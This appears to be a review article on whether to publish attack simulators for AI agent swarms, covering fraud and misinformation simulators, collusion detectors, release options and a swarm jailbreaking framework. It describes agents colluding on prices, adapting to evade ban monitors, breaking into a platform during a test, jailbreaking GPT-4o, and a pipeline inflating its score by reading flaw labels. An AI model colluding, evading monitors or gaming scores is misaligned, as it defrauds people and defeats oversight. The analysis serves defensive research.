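# Publishing attack simulators for AI agent swarms: defensive value, misuse risk and release norms

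## What an attack simulator for agent swarms is, and what can be released

An attack simulator is software that plays out a harmful operation, such as a fraud scheme, a misinformation campaign or a computer break-in, in a closed environment where researchers can measure it. In the newest simulators, the attackers are groups of AI agents that work together. Researchers build them to learn how much damage such groups could do and which defences would work. They must then decide how much of the software to publish, because a program that helps defenders prepare for an attack may also save attackers some work.

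### Agents, swarms and collusion

The agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model by itself only turns text into text. A developer makes it an agent by adding a harness, the code that holds its prompts, gives it tools and a memory, and coordinates it with other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness executes it and returns the outcome, and the model plans again. The paper uses "harness" only for the loop and calls the added tools and memory a "scaffold", but many writers use the terms interchangeably.

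An agent swarm consists of many AI agents that share information or goals and act together, with or without a leader. General news outlets began using the term after July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CBS News (2026), in *What is an "AI swarm"*, reported that roughly 1,200 agents took part, but METR, an evaluation organisation that investigated the break-in, counted about 700 in the attack itself and about 1,200 on an unsanctioned message board.

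Collusion is secret coordination between agents that breaks a system's rules and benefits them at others' expense. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion in human cartels to AI agents. In explicit collusion, firms communicate, such as through secret meetings or written agreements. In tacit collusion, they watch and match one another's moves without communicating, so an investigator has no message to find.

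Both explicit and tacit collusion have appeared among AI agents in simulated markets. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts an explicit case that Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, reported in February 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, running a business in a simulation called Vending-Bench, proposed common price levels to its rivals without being told to. Tacit collusion looks more fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices drifted to 22% above the competitive benchmark with two language-model agents and 36% with three, but only 3% with five. The effect disappeared when the agents competed against a different kind of pricing algorithm.

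Builders of attack simulators typically instruct the agents to collude, so the simulators don't show how collusion starts. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that collusion-like coordination arose fairly often without such instructions. A defence that works against agents told to collude may not work against agents that start colluding without being told to.

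### Why researchers want simulated swarms

Much of the demand for simulators comes from worry about political manipulation. In January 2026, *Science* published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a warning by 22 researchers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm by five properties: its agents have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

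The second property troubles defenders most. Platforms have generally caught coordinated fake accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be independent, such as the same text posted at the same hour. Agents that each write in their own voice and keep their own schedule show little of this similarity. To recalibrate their detectors, defenders need examples of swarm behaviour, which attackers do not share. Schroeder and colleagues argue that simulation "may be the only reliable window" into how these systems behave. They want researchers to place AI agents in synthetic social networks that copy a real platform's web of connections, posting rhythm and recommendation system, then use the resulting records to test and adjust detectors. Researchers could also use repeated runs to study the limits of a swarm's persuasive power and the strategies it adopts over longer periods.

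The article also calls for an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that would pool evidence about campaigns and offer sandboxes to vetted researchers. It takes no position on whether the simulators themselves should be open to everyone. The article offers strong support for building simulators but weaker support for posting them on the open internet, and its only access rule involves vetting.

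The warning is also a forecast, because nine months later Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of autonomy: people using AI to write content, people directing a set of synthetic personas, agents that adapt a campaign with reduced supervision, and swarms that revise their own intermediate goals. They think hybrid operations, in which people supply the judgement and local knowledge, are the nearer danger. Reach also doesn't guarantee influence. Research on Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, cited in the *Science* article itself, found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. People want simulated swarms because nobody has yet fully observed a real one attacking, but this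 also makes it hard to judge whether a given simulator is any good.

### Simulators, test ranges and offensive frameworks

People often use "simulator" for three kinds of software that carry quite different risks. What distinguishes them is the thing an agent's action touches.

In a simulator in the strict sense, agents act only on simulated users or machines. CyberBattleSim, the subject of Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021), is an early and very abstract example. Its attacking agent moves through a simulated company network without running any exploits. Each vulnerability is represented by a short description of the conditions under which it applies, the probability that the attack succeeds, and what the attacker gains. Microsoft released the code openly and considered this abstraction a safeguard, because an agent trained on such descriptions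 cannot operate a real computer.

The safeguard is weaker when the attack consists of language. In MultiAgent4Collusion, for example, which simulates fraud and misinformation, the victims are artificial, but a message that deceives them is ordinary text that someone could also send to a real person.

A test range runs agents against real software on isolated machines. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, from the US standards agency, says a range can include actual hardware and software as well as virtual components. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, built a range from 15 real web applications containing 110 vulnerabilities and 8 company-like networks with 156 internal hosts. They published the set-ups, the evaluation code and the dataset. The best of the six AI systems they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 working in the Codex harness, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks that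 began from a foothold inside a network. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used two of the institute's own ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. *AgentCyberRange* lists AISI's corporate range as closed, so the two teams made opposite choices about releasing similar ranges.

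Isolation blocks an agent's network traffic, but the agent can still find flaws in a test range's copies of real software, and every other copy has the same flaws. During the AgentCyberRange runs, agents discovered vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program. However, the range supplies targets and a way of scoring attacks, while the attacking agents are general coding tools that anyone can already obtain.

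An offensive agent framework directs AI agents against whatever computer the user names, without confining them to a test environment. Its makers sell or share it for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, but the software does not enforce that permission. ARTEX and Cairn, two open-source hacking agents that criminals began using in 2026, are examples.

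### The parts of a release

A research team usually has several release decisions to make, because a simulator has separate parts that differ in how much someone could do with them elsewhere.

| Part | What it is | Would it work outside the simulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The artificial platform, market or network | No; in a test range, though, the target software is real |
| Simulated victims | Agents that play users, customers or staff | No, but an attacker could rehearse messages on them |
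| Attacker prompts | Instructions that give agents their roles and goals | Often, with any capable model that does not refuse them |
| Coordination code | Software through which agents share information and divide work | Yes, once someone connects it to real accounts or tools |
| Learned strategies | Tactics that agents worked out or stored during runs | Sometimes, depending on how closely the simulation matched reality |
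| Detectors | Programs that flag colluding agents | Partly; accuracy may fall, and attackers can practise against them |
| Logs | Records of messages, reasoning and actions | They do not run, but may contain usable text and tactics |
| Paper | The account of the method and results | It does not run, but a skilled reader may rebuild the system from it |

Coordination code deserves the closest scrutiny. In a well-built simulator, the code that selects the swarm's next action is separate from the code that carries it out, which may be just a few functions that write to a fake platform. Replacing those functions with ones that write to a real platform can be a small job, depending on the simulator's design and on whether the real platform has defences, such as identity checks, that the simulated one lacked.

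Learned strategies transfer less predictably. In CyberBattleSim, an agent trained on a network of size 4 also did well on one of size 10 with the same general structure, and an agent trained on the larger network did well on the smaller one. Microsoft cautioned that an agent can also succeed by memorising a fixed sequence of moves, which doesn't work in other environments. A tactic written in plain words, such as advice on which kinds of post a moderator tends to remove, probably transfers better than a trained numerical policy because another model can read it.

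Defenders want detectors most, but a detector that succeeds in one simulation may not work in the field. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) built detectors that read the internal activity of each agent's model and combine the readings across the group. They fitted these on simulated committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. The detectors transferred almost perfectly to a card game with hidden signals, with the best method for each model scoring 0.99 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They transferred only partly to environments made by other teams, where collusion had emerged without instruction. In one of those environments, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor that read only the transcript would have had almost no evidence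 of it. The method also needs access to the models' internal activity, which a social network does not have when someone else runs the swarm.

### Release options and uplift

Open release means anyone can download the material. Nobody can undo it, since copies survive on private machines after the authors delete the original. In a staged release, the authors publish in steps, with time between them to watch for misuse and prepare defences, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. They can stop after any step, but they cannot withdraw what they have already published.

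In coordinated disclosure, researchers first tell whoever can fix a flaw, then publish after a fix or a deadline. This suits a bug in one company's product. When a swarm exploits people's habit of trusting apparent majorities, there is no single owner to notify and no patch to wait for. Under gated access, only applicants who have passed a check and accepted conditions receive the material. The researchers can stop granting access later, but anyone who already has the files keeps them. If users instead run the simulator on the researchers' servers, closing a user's account ends that person's use of it. Non-publication is the easiest choice to reverse because the researchers can still publish later, but defenders cannot recover the lost time, and a leak would have the same effect as an open release.

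A team can mix these options, for instance by publishing the paper and the detectors, restricting access to the logs and keeping the coordination code private. The benefit of withholding code depends on how much the paper reveals. If the paper describes the system completely, withholding the code only delays others until they rebuild it, and coding agents have shortened that delay.

Uplift ought to guide the choice of what to release. It is how much more harm an attacker can do with a publication than with what was already available, so routine infrastructure code may provide more uplift than a frightening demonstration. Estimating it requires a list of substitutes, which are other tools that would help an attacker in much the same way. For example, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments showing that small models on ordinary hardware can already write short political messages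 in the voice of an invented persona, so a simulator's sample posts probably add little. The uplift from coordination code is harder to judge. Reid and colleagues note that commercial coding tools already hand sub-tasks to parallel worker agents, which gives an attacker a general substitute, but code that helps personas evade a platform's bans might have none. Uplift also depends on the attacker, since a state agency can write its own harness and a lone fraudster may not be able to, and it changes as new tools appear.

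The case for publishing a simulator is that defenders need to run it to test their own systems against it. If a paper reports only that a simulated swarm evaded one detector, other teams have reason to worry but cannot check their own detectors. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that without open and reproducible test ranges, researchers will be slow to notice new offensive abilities. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes in the simulator, which is especially important when there is no real swarm to compare it with. And if capable attackers can build their own simulator anyway, secrecy mainly hurts smaller defenders who cannot.

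The argument against release is that the same public download also reaches people who could not have written the coordination code themselves. Schroeder and colleagues observe that open-source releases have already lowered the barriers to AI-driven influence campaigns. They also expect attackers to adapt, for example by training swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots movements. A published detector would let attackers test their swarms in private until they evade it, whereas defenders have to deploy what they learn across live systems before it protects anyone. The risk grows as simulators become more realistic. CyberBattleSim was safe to share because it was abstract, which Microsoft acknowledged was also a significant limitation. A more realistic simulator gives defenders a better test, but it also leaves attackers less to change before they can use it.

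## Two fraud and misinformation simulators published in full

Two papers with the same first author, Qibing Ren of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, released their attack simulators in full. Both link to public code and print the prompts that give the attacking agents their roles. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, July 2025) presented MultiAgent4Collusion, which simulates misinformation on a social network and fraud on a shopping site. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) followed with MultiAgentFinancialFraudBench (MAFF-Bench), which covers financial scams. The second paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

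### How one time step works

Both teams built on OASIS, an open-source social media simulator that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed to run up to a million language-model agents on simplified versions of X and Reddit. The platform is a database of users, posts, comments and follow links. On the X version, a recommendation system shows each agent popular posts from accounts it follows, along with posts from strangers selected by shared interests, recency and the author's follower count. Each agent has its own probability of being active in each hour of the day. When an agent becomes active, it reads its feed, chooses among 21 actions such as liking, reposting, commenting or doing nothing, and writes down its reason. The database records the result, which changes what other agents see next.

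OASIS has no teams, so MultiAgent4Collusion adds them. For a malicious agent, one round goes roughly like this:

1. The recommendation system delivers posts, as it does for any user, but the agent can tell which ones come from accomplices.
2. The agent's model receives those posts along with its memory, a summary of how the group's posts are doing, and lessons from earlier rounds. It then chooses one or more actions.
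3. Other users react or ignore the result, and the counts of likes, reposts and comments change.
4. After several steps, the agent compares those changes with what it had tried to achieve and writes at most five short, general lessons.
5. The lessons go to the rest of the group, whose members read them before acting again.

The loop changes the agents by changing the text in their prompts, without retraining the model, so a person can read what they have learned and another model can use it. When the team removed the reflection step, the groups did less harm and adapted less. Removing only the lessons from other members also weakened them. Much of the added danger in this simulator therefore comes from the coordination code, which is the part most likely to work elsewhere.

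### Groups with and without a leader

MultiAgent4Collusion can organise the attackers into a centralised or a decentralised group. In a centralised group, a leader agent reviews the group's overall progress, looks for topics that are attracting little attention, and broadcasts tasks to active members. In a decentralised group, no agent gives orders, and each one decides whether to support the accomplices' posts that appear in its own feed.

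The standard experiment had 900 benign and 100 malicious agents, and the team ran each version ten times. Most runs used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Each agent had on average a 2% chance of acting in any step, so about 20 of the 1,000 acted in each step, about two of them malicious. To measure harm, the team counted only what benign agents did with malicious content. It counted their likes, reposts and supportive comments on the social network, and the sales and profits of dishonest sellers on the shopping site.

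Decentralised groups did more harm in both settings. Ren, Xie and colleagues attribute this to independent agents trying more approaches and sharing what worked, while members who took orders from a leader came to behave alike. If this holds outside the simulation, defenders cannot stop a swarm by finding and removing its leader. But the team confirmed the result only with another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A leader running on a much stronger model might plan well enough to reverse the result.

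The paper gives two accounts of how harm depends on the number of attackers. Its introduction describes a "phase transition", in which adding one malicious agent lowers the amount of misinformation and harm rises significantly only with more than ten. The paper suggests this is because a lone agent keeps feeding the recommendation system the content it prefers, at the expense of other false posts. The results section mentions no threshold and reports that likes, comments and reposts rise steadily from 1 agent to 100, with smaller gains at the upper end. The accounts are compatible if the drop happens between zero agents and one, because the results section begins its comparison at one. Even so, when a platform should worry depends on whether harm has a threshold at ten agents or rises smoothly and then flattens. Anyone with the code can rerun the experiment to find out which is right, which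 is a modest argument for publishing it.

The team also tried three defences. "Pre-bunking" gave benign agents general advice about spotting misinformation. "Debunking" put a warning on every malicious post from the middle of the run. In the third defence, GPT-4 read agents' recent posts and comments and banned the agents it judged harmful. The detector's average accuracy fell from 94.7% at the second check to 91.3% at the tenth, as surviving agents studied the bans and imitated ordinary users.

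Those percentages make the detector look better than it was, because nine in ten agents were benign at the start and a detector that labeled every agent benign would have scored about 90%. Recall, the share of malicious agents that a detector catches, is more informative, and the paper reports that it gradually fell as the agents adapted.

Debunking worked best. It slowed the spread of misinformation, and the dishonest sellers' profits stopped growing. The attackers responded by writing many more new posts and wording them more carefully, but the paper's conclusion that traditional interventions "fail" goes further than this experiment supports. The experiment favored debunking because the simulated platform identified every malicious post without error, which Ren, Xie and colleagues acknowledge no real platform could count on.

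### Twenty-eight kinds of fraud

MAFF-Bench adds private messages and money transfers to OASIS, so an attack can run from a public post to a payment. In a typical scam, an attacker makes contact, builds trust in private, then asks for money. The scenarios come from a Stanford taxonomy of fraud and cover 28 types, including lottery scams, fake charities, work-at-home schemes and romance fraud. The team used DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China, to generate the starting posts and kept 100 for each type.

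The main experiments had 100 benign and 10 malicious agents. Ren, Zheng and colleagues measured success in two ways. The conversation-level rate is the share of private conversations between a malicious and a benign agent that ended in fraud. The population-level rate is the share of benign agents that were defrauded. The second rate can be low even when the first is high if the malicious agents talk to few benign ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents succeeded in 64% of their private conversations and defrauded 17% of the benign agents. DeepSeek-R1 agents succeeded in a slightly smaller share of conversations, 60.2%, but defrauded 41% of the benign agents, because they commented so often that their posts kept returning to other users' feeds.

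The main evidence on collusion also came from runs with DeepSeek-R1. Letting the attackers communicate privately raised the share of victims from 17% to 41% and the conversation-level rate from 35% to 60.2%. The attackers assigned one another roles, such as relatives or officials, and often approached the same target. With DeepSeek-R1, 41% of the simulated users were privately contacted by at least two attackers, compared with 6% with DeepSeek-V3.

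The researchers tested 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier and well behind those available in late 2026. They report a strong correlation between a model's general ability and its success at fraud. The weakest models did defraud very few agents, but ability alone explains little among the most capable ones. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest general score and defrauded 6% of the population, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored about the same as DeepSeek-R1, defrauded 5%. Refusals do not explain these differences, since almost every model carried out the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers call the most conservative, refused 0.3% of the time, and Llama-3.1-405B often chose to do nothing.

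The table shows how the share of victims changed when the team altered one condition at a time.

| Change | Attackers' model | Share of victims |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can coordinate in private | DeepSeek-R1 | 17% → 41% |
| Warnings on malicious posts and private chats | DeepSeek-V3 | 15% → 10% |
| A monitor bans suspicious accounts | DeepSeek-V3 | 15% → 3% |
| All benign agents share warnings about scams | DeepSeek-V3 | 15% → 2% |
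| 500 benign agents instead of 100 | DeepSeek-V3 | 12% → 1.4% |
| Victims run on Qwen-2.5-72B instead of Qwen-2.5-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 11% → 4% |
| Victims run on DeepSeek-V3 instead of Qwen-2.5-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 11% → 1% |

The starting figure for DeepSeek-V3 varies between experiments, at 11%, 12% or 15%, so a change of a few points may be noise. Collusion and banning have much larger effects than that, but warnings do not. In private chats, the fraudsters' success rate rose slightly after warnings appeared, from 45.8% to 50%.

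The banning result looks most useful to a platform. The monitor, itself a language model, read each account's public posts and comments, gave it a risk score and removed accounts above a threshold. It caught 74.5% of the malicious agents and banned no benign ones. In a harder test, the remaining attackers saw what each banned accomplice had posted and adjusted their behaviour. Over five rounds of bans, the monitor's recall dropped from about 90% to about 75%, but it still banned no benign agents. One attacker escaped by posting mostly about art and charity and only occasionally asking for money.

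However, a perfect record on 100 benign agents is weak evidence of how a monitor would perform on a real platform. A monitor that wrongly bans one user in 10,000 would probably pass this test, but on a network with 100 million users it would ban 10,000 innocent accounts. Sharing warnings worked about as well as banning and needs no detector, although it depends on victims speaking up. In the simulation, the benefit was nearly as large when only half of the benign agents took part.

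### Whether simulated victims behave like people

The attackers are the same in the last two rows of the table, but replacing the victims' model lowered the share of victims from 11% to 1%, as large a relative drop as any defence achieved. The figures in the other rows therefore also depend partly on the victims' model. The 41% for DeepSeek-R1, for example, partly reflects how easy Qwen-2.5-32B is to deceive. Applying that figure to people would require knowing which model, if any, is about as easy to deceive as a person.

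OASIS has some support from human data. Yang and colleagues replayed 198 real cases of information spreading on Twitter, using the actual users' profiles, follow links and hours of activity. The simulated spread differed from the real one by about 30% on a standard error measure. The simulation showed no clear bias in the number of users reached or the breadth of the spread, but its chains of reposts were too short. In a separate test on the Reddit version, agents reacted to an initial like much as people had. After an initial dislike, agents went along with it, whereas people tended to correct it. This difference could make coordinated bad reviews, one of the attacks in the shopping simulation, look more powerful than they are.

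Neither attack simulator kept the conditions under which OASIS matched real data. Both link their agents at random, with a 10% chance of a connection between any two, so no account has the huge following that a few accounts have on a real network. MAFF-Bench also makes every agent act at every step. When Yang and colleagues made a similar change to OASIS by removing the real activity patterns, it no longer reproduced real spreading accurately. The evidence for OASIS therefore doesn't apply to either simulator without new tests.

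Researchers have raised this problem about simulated publics in general. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) tested several ways of imitating X users in English and German, and concluded that researchers should check a simulation against real behaviour in the same setting they fitted its parts to. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that many studies ask human raters whether the output seems plausible, or compare overall statistics, and that neither check shows that a model reproduces what individuals do.

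Two studies from 2026 made the comparison person by person. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, showed them Reddit comments, and asked again. Six language models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographic details and personality traits. When the models were also given the person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no systematic lean in either direction, though their errors for individuals still averaged between 0.64 and 0.82 points on a five-point scale. Without the starting opinion, all six failed. The simulated opinions also changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts, and the models could not predict which comments people would find convincing.

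Those results are directly relevant to both attack simulators, whose benign agents have an age, a gender and personality scores, but no measured opinions. Pohl and colleagues found that such personas did not consistently make the simulation more accurate. They also warn of "simulation drift", in which small errors in each round change the starting point of the next, so a long run can move away from human behaviour even if it began with real data.

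Simulated agents may also tie sharing too closely to belief. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) compared simulated answers with those of 1,571 real respondents to three surveys on misinformation. People often share things they don't believe, for amusement or to show whose side they are on. In the climate survey, for instance, the correlation between believing a false claim and being willing to share it was 0.42 among people and about 0.96 among simulated respondents. MultiAgent4Collusion counts reposts as a measure of harm. If its agents repost mainly what they believe, a warning label that undermines belief will probably stop more reposts in the simulation than it would in reality. The models in the study also largely ignored information about respondents' social contacts, which helped predict real people's answers. Swarms that fake popular support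 work through this kind of social influence.

Simulations can also understate the risk, because people may be easier to deceive than a strong model. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 volunteers texted with two partners for a week without being told that one was an AI agent. The agent followed a plan based on romance scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% complied for the agent and 18% for the human. The sample was small and came mostly from a university, the human partners had only six hours of training, and installing an app is a far smaller risk than sending savings to a stranger. Still, the study is direct evidence about people, and it makes the 1% success rate against DeepSeek-V3 a poor guide to human safety.

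Even a realistic simulated platform would not establish which defences work. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) points out that earlier simulations checked whether the environment resembled a real one, not whether an intervention had the same effect on agents as on people. It compares its simulated effects with the results of a field experiment on humans. The published papers report no such test for either attack simulator, so their rankings of warnings, bans and shared alerts are hypotheses for a platform to test. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which also has one model try to scam another, is more open about this limit. It says that real victims have emotions and background knowledge and can act outside the chat, such as by phoning a relative, all of which a language-only agent can hardly reproduce.

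### What the papers say about release

Neither paper discusses the question in more than a few sentences. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* acknowledges in its impact statement that others could misuse the same capabilities for disinformation or large-scale fraud. Ren, Xie and colleagues propose "controlled releases of the technology", better content moderation and continuous monitoring as safeguards. Yet their abstract links to a public repository, and their appendix prints the attackers' role instructions, the reflection prompt and a prompt for avoiding detection after a ban. They may have meant that future, more capable versions should have controls, but they do not explain who would control a release, who would qualify for access, or why this version did not need controls.

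The ethics statement in *When AI Agents Collude Online* contains no discussion of whether to release the simulator. Ren, Zheng and colleagues state that the study involved no human subjects or private data and that it releases no harmful knowledge, such as weapon synthesis. They don't address the main concern about a fraud simulator, which is whether its code and prompts would help someone commit fraud. This paper's appendix, too, includes the attackers' prompts. It also describes agents that produced the outline of a phishing website, a fake site for stealing personal details, although their instructions allowed only text. The public project page has two further cases of collusion. Conference ethics rules did not prevent publication in this form.

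### What a fraudster could gain

The prompts would probably give a fraudster little help. They state a goal, list the available actions and summarise how the recommendation system ranks posts, which X has published. A fraudster could write similar prompts in an afternoon. The sample scam posts would be no harder to reproduce, since a general-purpose model wrote them.

The loop of shared memory and reflection would be more useful to a fraudster. It lets agents learn from results and share what they learn, and the experiments suggest that this increases harm. To use it on a real platform, a fraudster would have to replace the simulated actions with real ones, obtain accounts, keep them from being banned, and find a way to receive and launder money. The simulators offer limited help with avoiding bans and none with the other steps. Part of the coordination also depends on agents recognising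 their accomplices' posts, which the simulation lets them do. A fraudster could easily reproduce this with a shared list of accounts, but a platform can look for the pattern left by many accounts that repeatedly support one another.

Gressel and colleagues' interviews with 145 scam industry insiders suggest that code has not been the main obstacle for large operations. Most of the insiders were trafficking survivors who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, chiefly to translate, polish and draft messages. A team leader had told one insider that a copy of a fake investment website, including its source code, cost a little over $200. Some syndicates had their own AI specialists. Cost was the main barrier to full automation, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model by the message.

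A research simulator offers groups like these little that they could not build or buy. But cost becomes less of a barrier as models get cheaper, and the interviews don't cover small-time fraudsters who have no programmers or workforce. If the release substantially helps anyone, it is most likely a fraudster of this kind who can adapt open-source code with the help of a coding agent. It is unknown how many such people there are, or whether they would choose this code over a general agent framework.

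Misuse would also be hard to recognise. A fraudster who downloaded the code would run it privately, and its messages would look like any others written by a language model, so a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that the release was harmless.

### What defenders gained

The papers gave defenders three ideas to test, which were judging accounts by their behaviour over time instead of post by post, expecting attackers to learn from bans, and encouraging users to warn one another. The first idea addresses a weakness that Gressel and colleagues found when they ran 250 synthetic romance-scam dialogues through filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google. The filters correctly flagged none of them, because each message looked friendly by itself. The MAFF-Bench monitor covers a longer record, but only of public activity, so it would miss a scam that begins in private.

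Defenders could have learned all of this from the papers alone. The code also lets others build better simulators. The one clear example is MAFF-Bench, which reuses the memory and reflection design of MultiAgent4Collusion and adds private conversations, payments and a wider range of fraud. But the two teams overlap, so Ren and his co-authors could have done this without making anything public. Neither paper describes a trial with a real platform. Rose and colleagues tested their detectors on other teams' environments and found a weakness that the detectors' home environment had hidden, which shows how outsiders can benefit from shared simulators.

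A more limited release could have preserved much of this benefit. Gressel and colleagues published their synthetic scam dialogues, the code that generated them and the code for testing content filters. They withheld the agent's source code and prompts, which they judged would materially help a scammer, but offered the source code to verified researchers with ethical approval. They also reported their findings to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025. Their greater caution makes sense, because their agent already ran on WhatsApp and had deceived real people, which put it closer to practical use than anything in the two simulators. MultiAgent4Collusion and MAFF-Bench could still have been released in a similar way, with the platform, benign agents, monitors and recorded runs made public and the attackers' coordination loop given only to researchers who apply. Outsiders could then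 have tested a detector on the recorded attacks, but they would have had to apply for access to test it against attackers that adapt to it. That would have been a real loss, since adaptation is one of the main findings of both papers.

The doubts about simulated victims weaken the case for full release more than they reduce the risk. Defenders need the simulated public to resemble a real one if they are to learn whether warnings or bans will protect people, while attackers need that resemblance less. Tactics learned against Qwen-2.5-32B may fail on people, but the reflection loop can use any feedback it receives, so an attacker willing to experiment on real people could refine the tactics using their responses.

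## An open swarm framework with its harmful outputs held back

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked-out argument for publishing swarm-attack, a framework from the Norwegian research institute Simula. Neither fraud simulator came with such an argument. Swarm-attack uses a group of small language models to try to break the safeguards of other AI systems and to look for flaws in software. The team plans to release the harness, the agents' roles, the attack strategies and the scores to everyone. It plans to withhold the responses that a person confirmed to be harmful, though researchers can request them.

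The agents share a memory, take different roles and use evolutionary search to improve their attempts, varying and recombining earlier ones over successive rounds. They run on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, which is small enough for a laptop and roughly a thousandth the size of the strongest commercial models. In one of the two experiments, the agents attacked commercial models through their ordinary online interfaces, so this half of the framework has already worked outside a simulation.

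### Automated scores and usable harm

The first experiment tested jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Five copies of the small model made 225 attempts on each of two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, over 15 rounds. Another language model graded every response, and a score of 0.6 or more counted as a success. A person then read the apparent successes and decided which contained harmful content that someone could act on.

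| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes by automated score, first two rounds | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| Successes by automated score, last eight rounds | 65.8% | 46.7% |
| Successes by automated score, all rounds | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Usable harm confirmed by hand, all rounds | 45.8% | 0% |

About 103 of the 137 apparent successes against GPT-4o were real, but none of the 90 against Claude Sonnet 4 were. The apparent success rate against Claude rose sevenfold between the first rounds and the last without yielding any usable content, so the search had improved only the automated scores. A safety team that trusted those scores would have concluded that both models had failed badly.

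The gap between the models is better supported than the exact rates. Three automated graders using StrongREJECT, a published rubric for judging jailbreaks, found the same gap. The rates come from one annotator who read the responses once and kept no record of individual decisions, so nobody can calculate how often a second reader would have agreed. The annotator also read only the responses that the first judge had counted as successes, so the true rates could be higher, and the zero for Claude is based on only 90 of 225 responses. The team has not tested current models.

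The GPT-4o result is the worrying one for a release decision, because a harness using a model that runs on a laptop repeatedly extracted harmful content from a commercial product. Releasing the harness helps attackers less because they already have alternatives. Riegler and colleagues cite automated jailbreaking methods that other researchers had published since 2023. How much the release still helps attackers depends partly on which models remain vulnerable to swarm-attack.

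### Nine planted flaws

The second experiment used SwarmApp, a program in which the team had planted nine flaws, each of a different standard type, such as a hard-coded password. The full pipeline first searches the source code with fixed text patterns and with searches tailored to each agent's role, and the small model reads the results and flags suspicious lines. It then feeds the program unusual inputs, starting from a set the team wrote by hand, while a standard debugging tool reports memory errors. The pipeline found six flaws with three agents, eight with five, and all nine with seven.

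The team then switched off the handmade inputs, the fixed patterns and a step that corrected the model's labels. Without these, the model produced no input that crashed the program. It flagged six lines of code, two of which matched planted flaws, and named the type of flaw correctly in one case.

Riegler and colleagues conclude that offensive capability belongs to the model, the harness and the test protocol together. But their breakdown of how the pipeline found each flaw suggests that the model contributed little. It credits the small model with one of the nine flaws, the hard-coded password, which a role-specific search had also found. The other eight came from searches, patterns and handmade inputs, which security engineers were using long before language models. In this experiment, the harness was largely conventional security tools and the expertise of the people who set them up.

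Those people also knew which flaws the tools had to find. They developed the pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws, and added a search for a particular kind of arithmetic error to the last version because earlier ones kept missing it. The paper calls the perfect score "close to a fixed point of its own design". The software had achieved an earlier perfect score by reading the names of the flaws from comments in the source code. After the team removed those labels, the five-agent version found eight. The team deserves credit for reporting the mistake, which an outsider could hardly have noticed without the code.

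The experiment is good evidence that a single score can hide which part of the system did the work, but it does little to show that a swarm of tiny models can find flaws in real software. The team has so far reported results on only one planted target, and the number of flaws the model identified from its own reading of the code ranged from zero to four across runs of the same configuration.

### How much a harness adds

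Stronger evidence comes from AgentFlow, a system from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and partners that designs harnesses automatically. It generates a harness, runs it, and uses the error reports and records to diagnose what went wrong and generate a better one. The *Daily Scholar Papers Report* (2026), a research digest, quotes the developers' claim that design choices around a fixed model can move its success rate from 20% to 80% on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks. AgentFlow's own search started at 35.2% and reached 84.3%, using Claude Opus 4.6 throughout.

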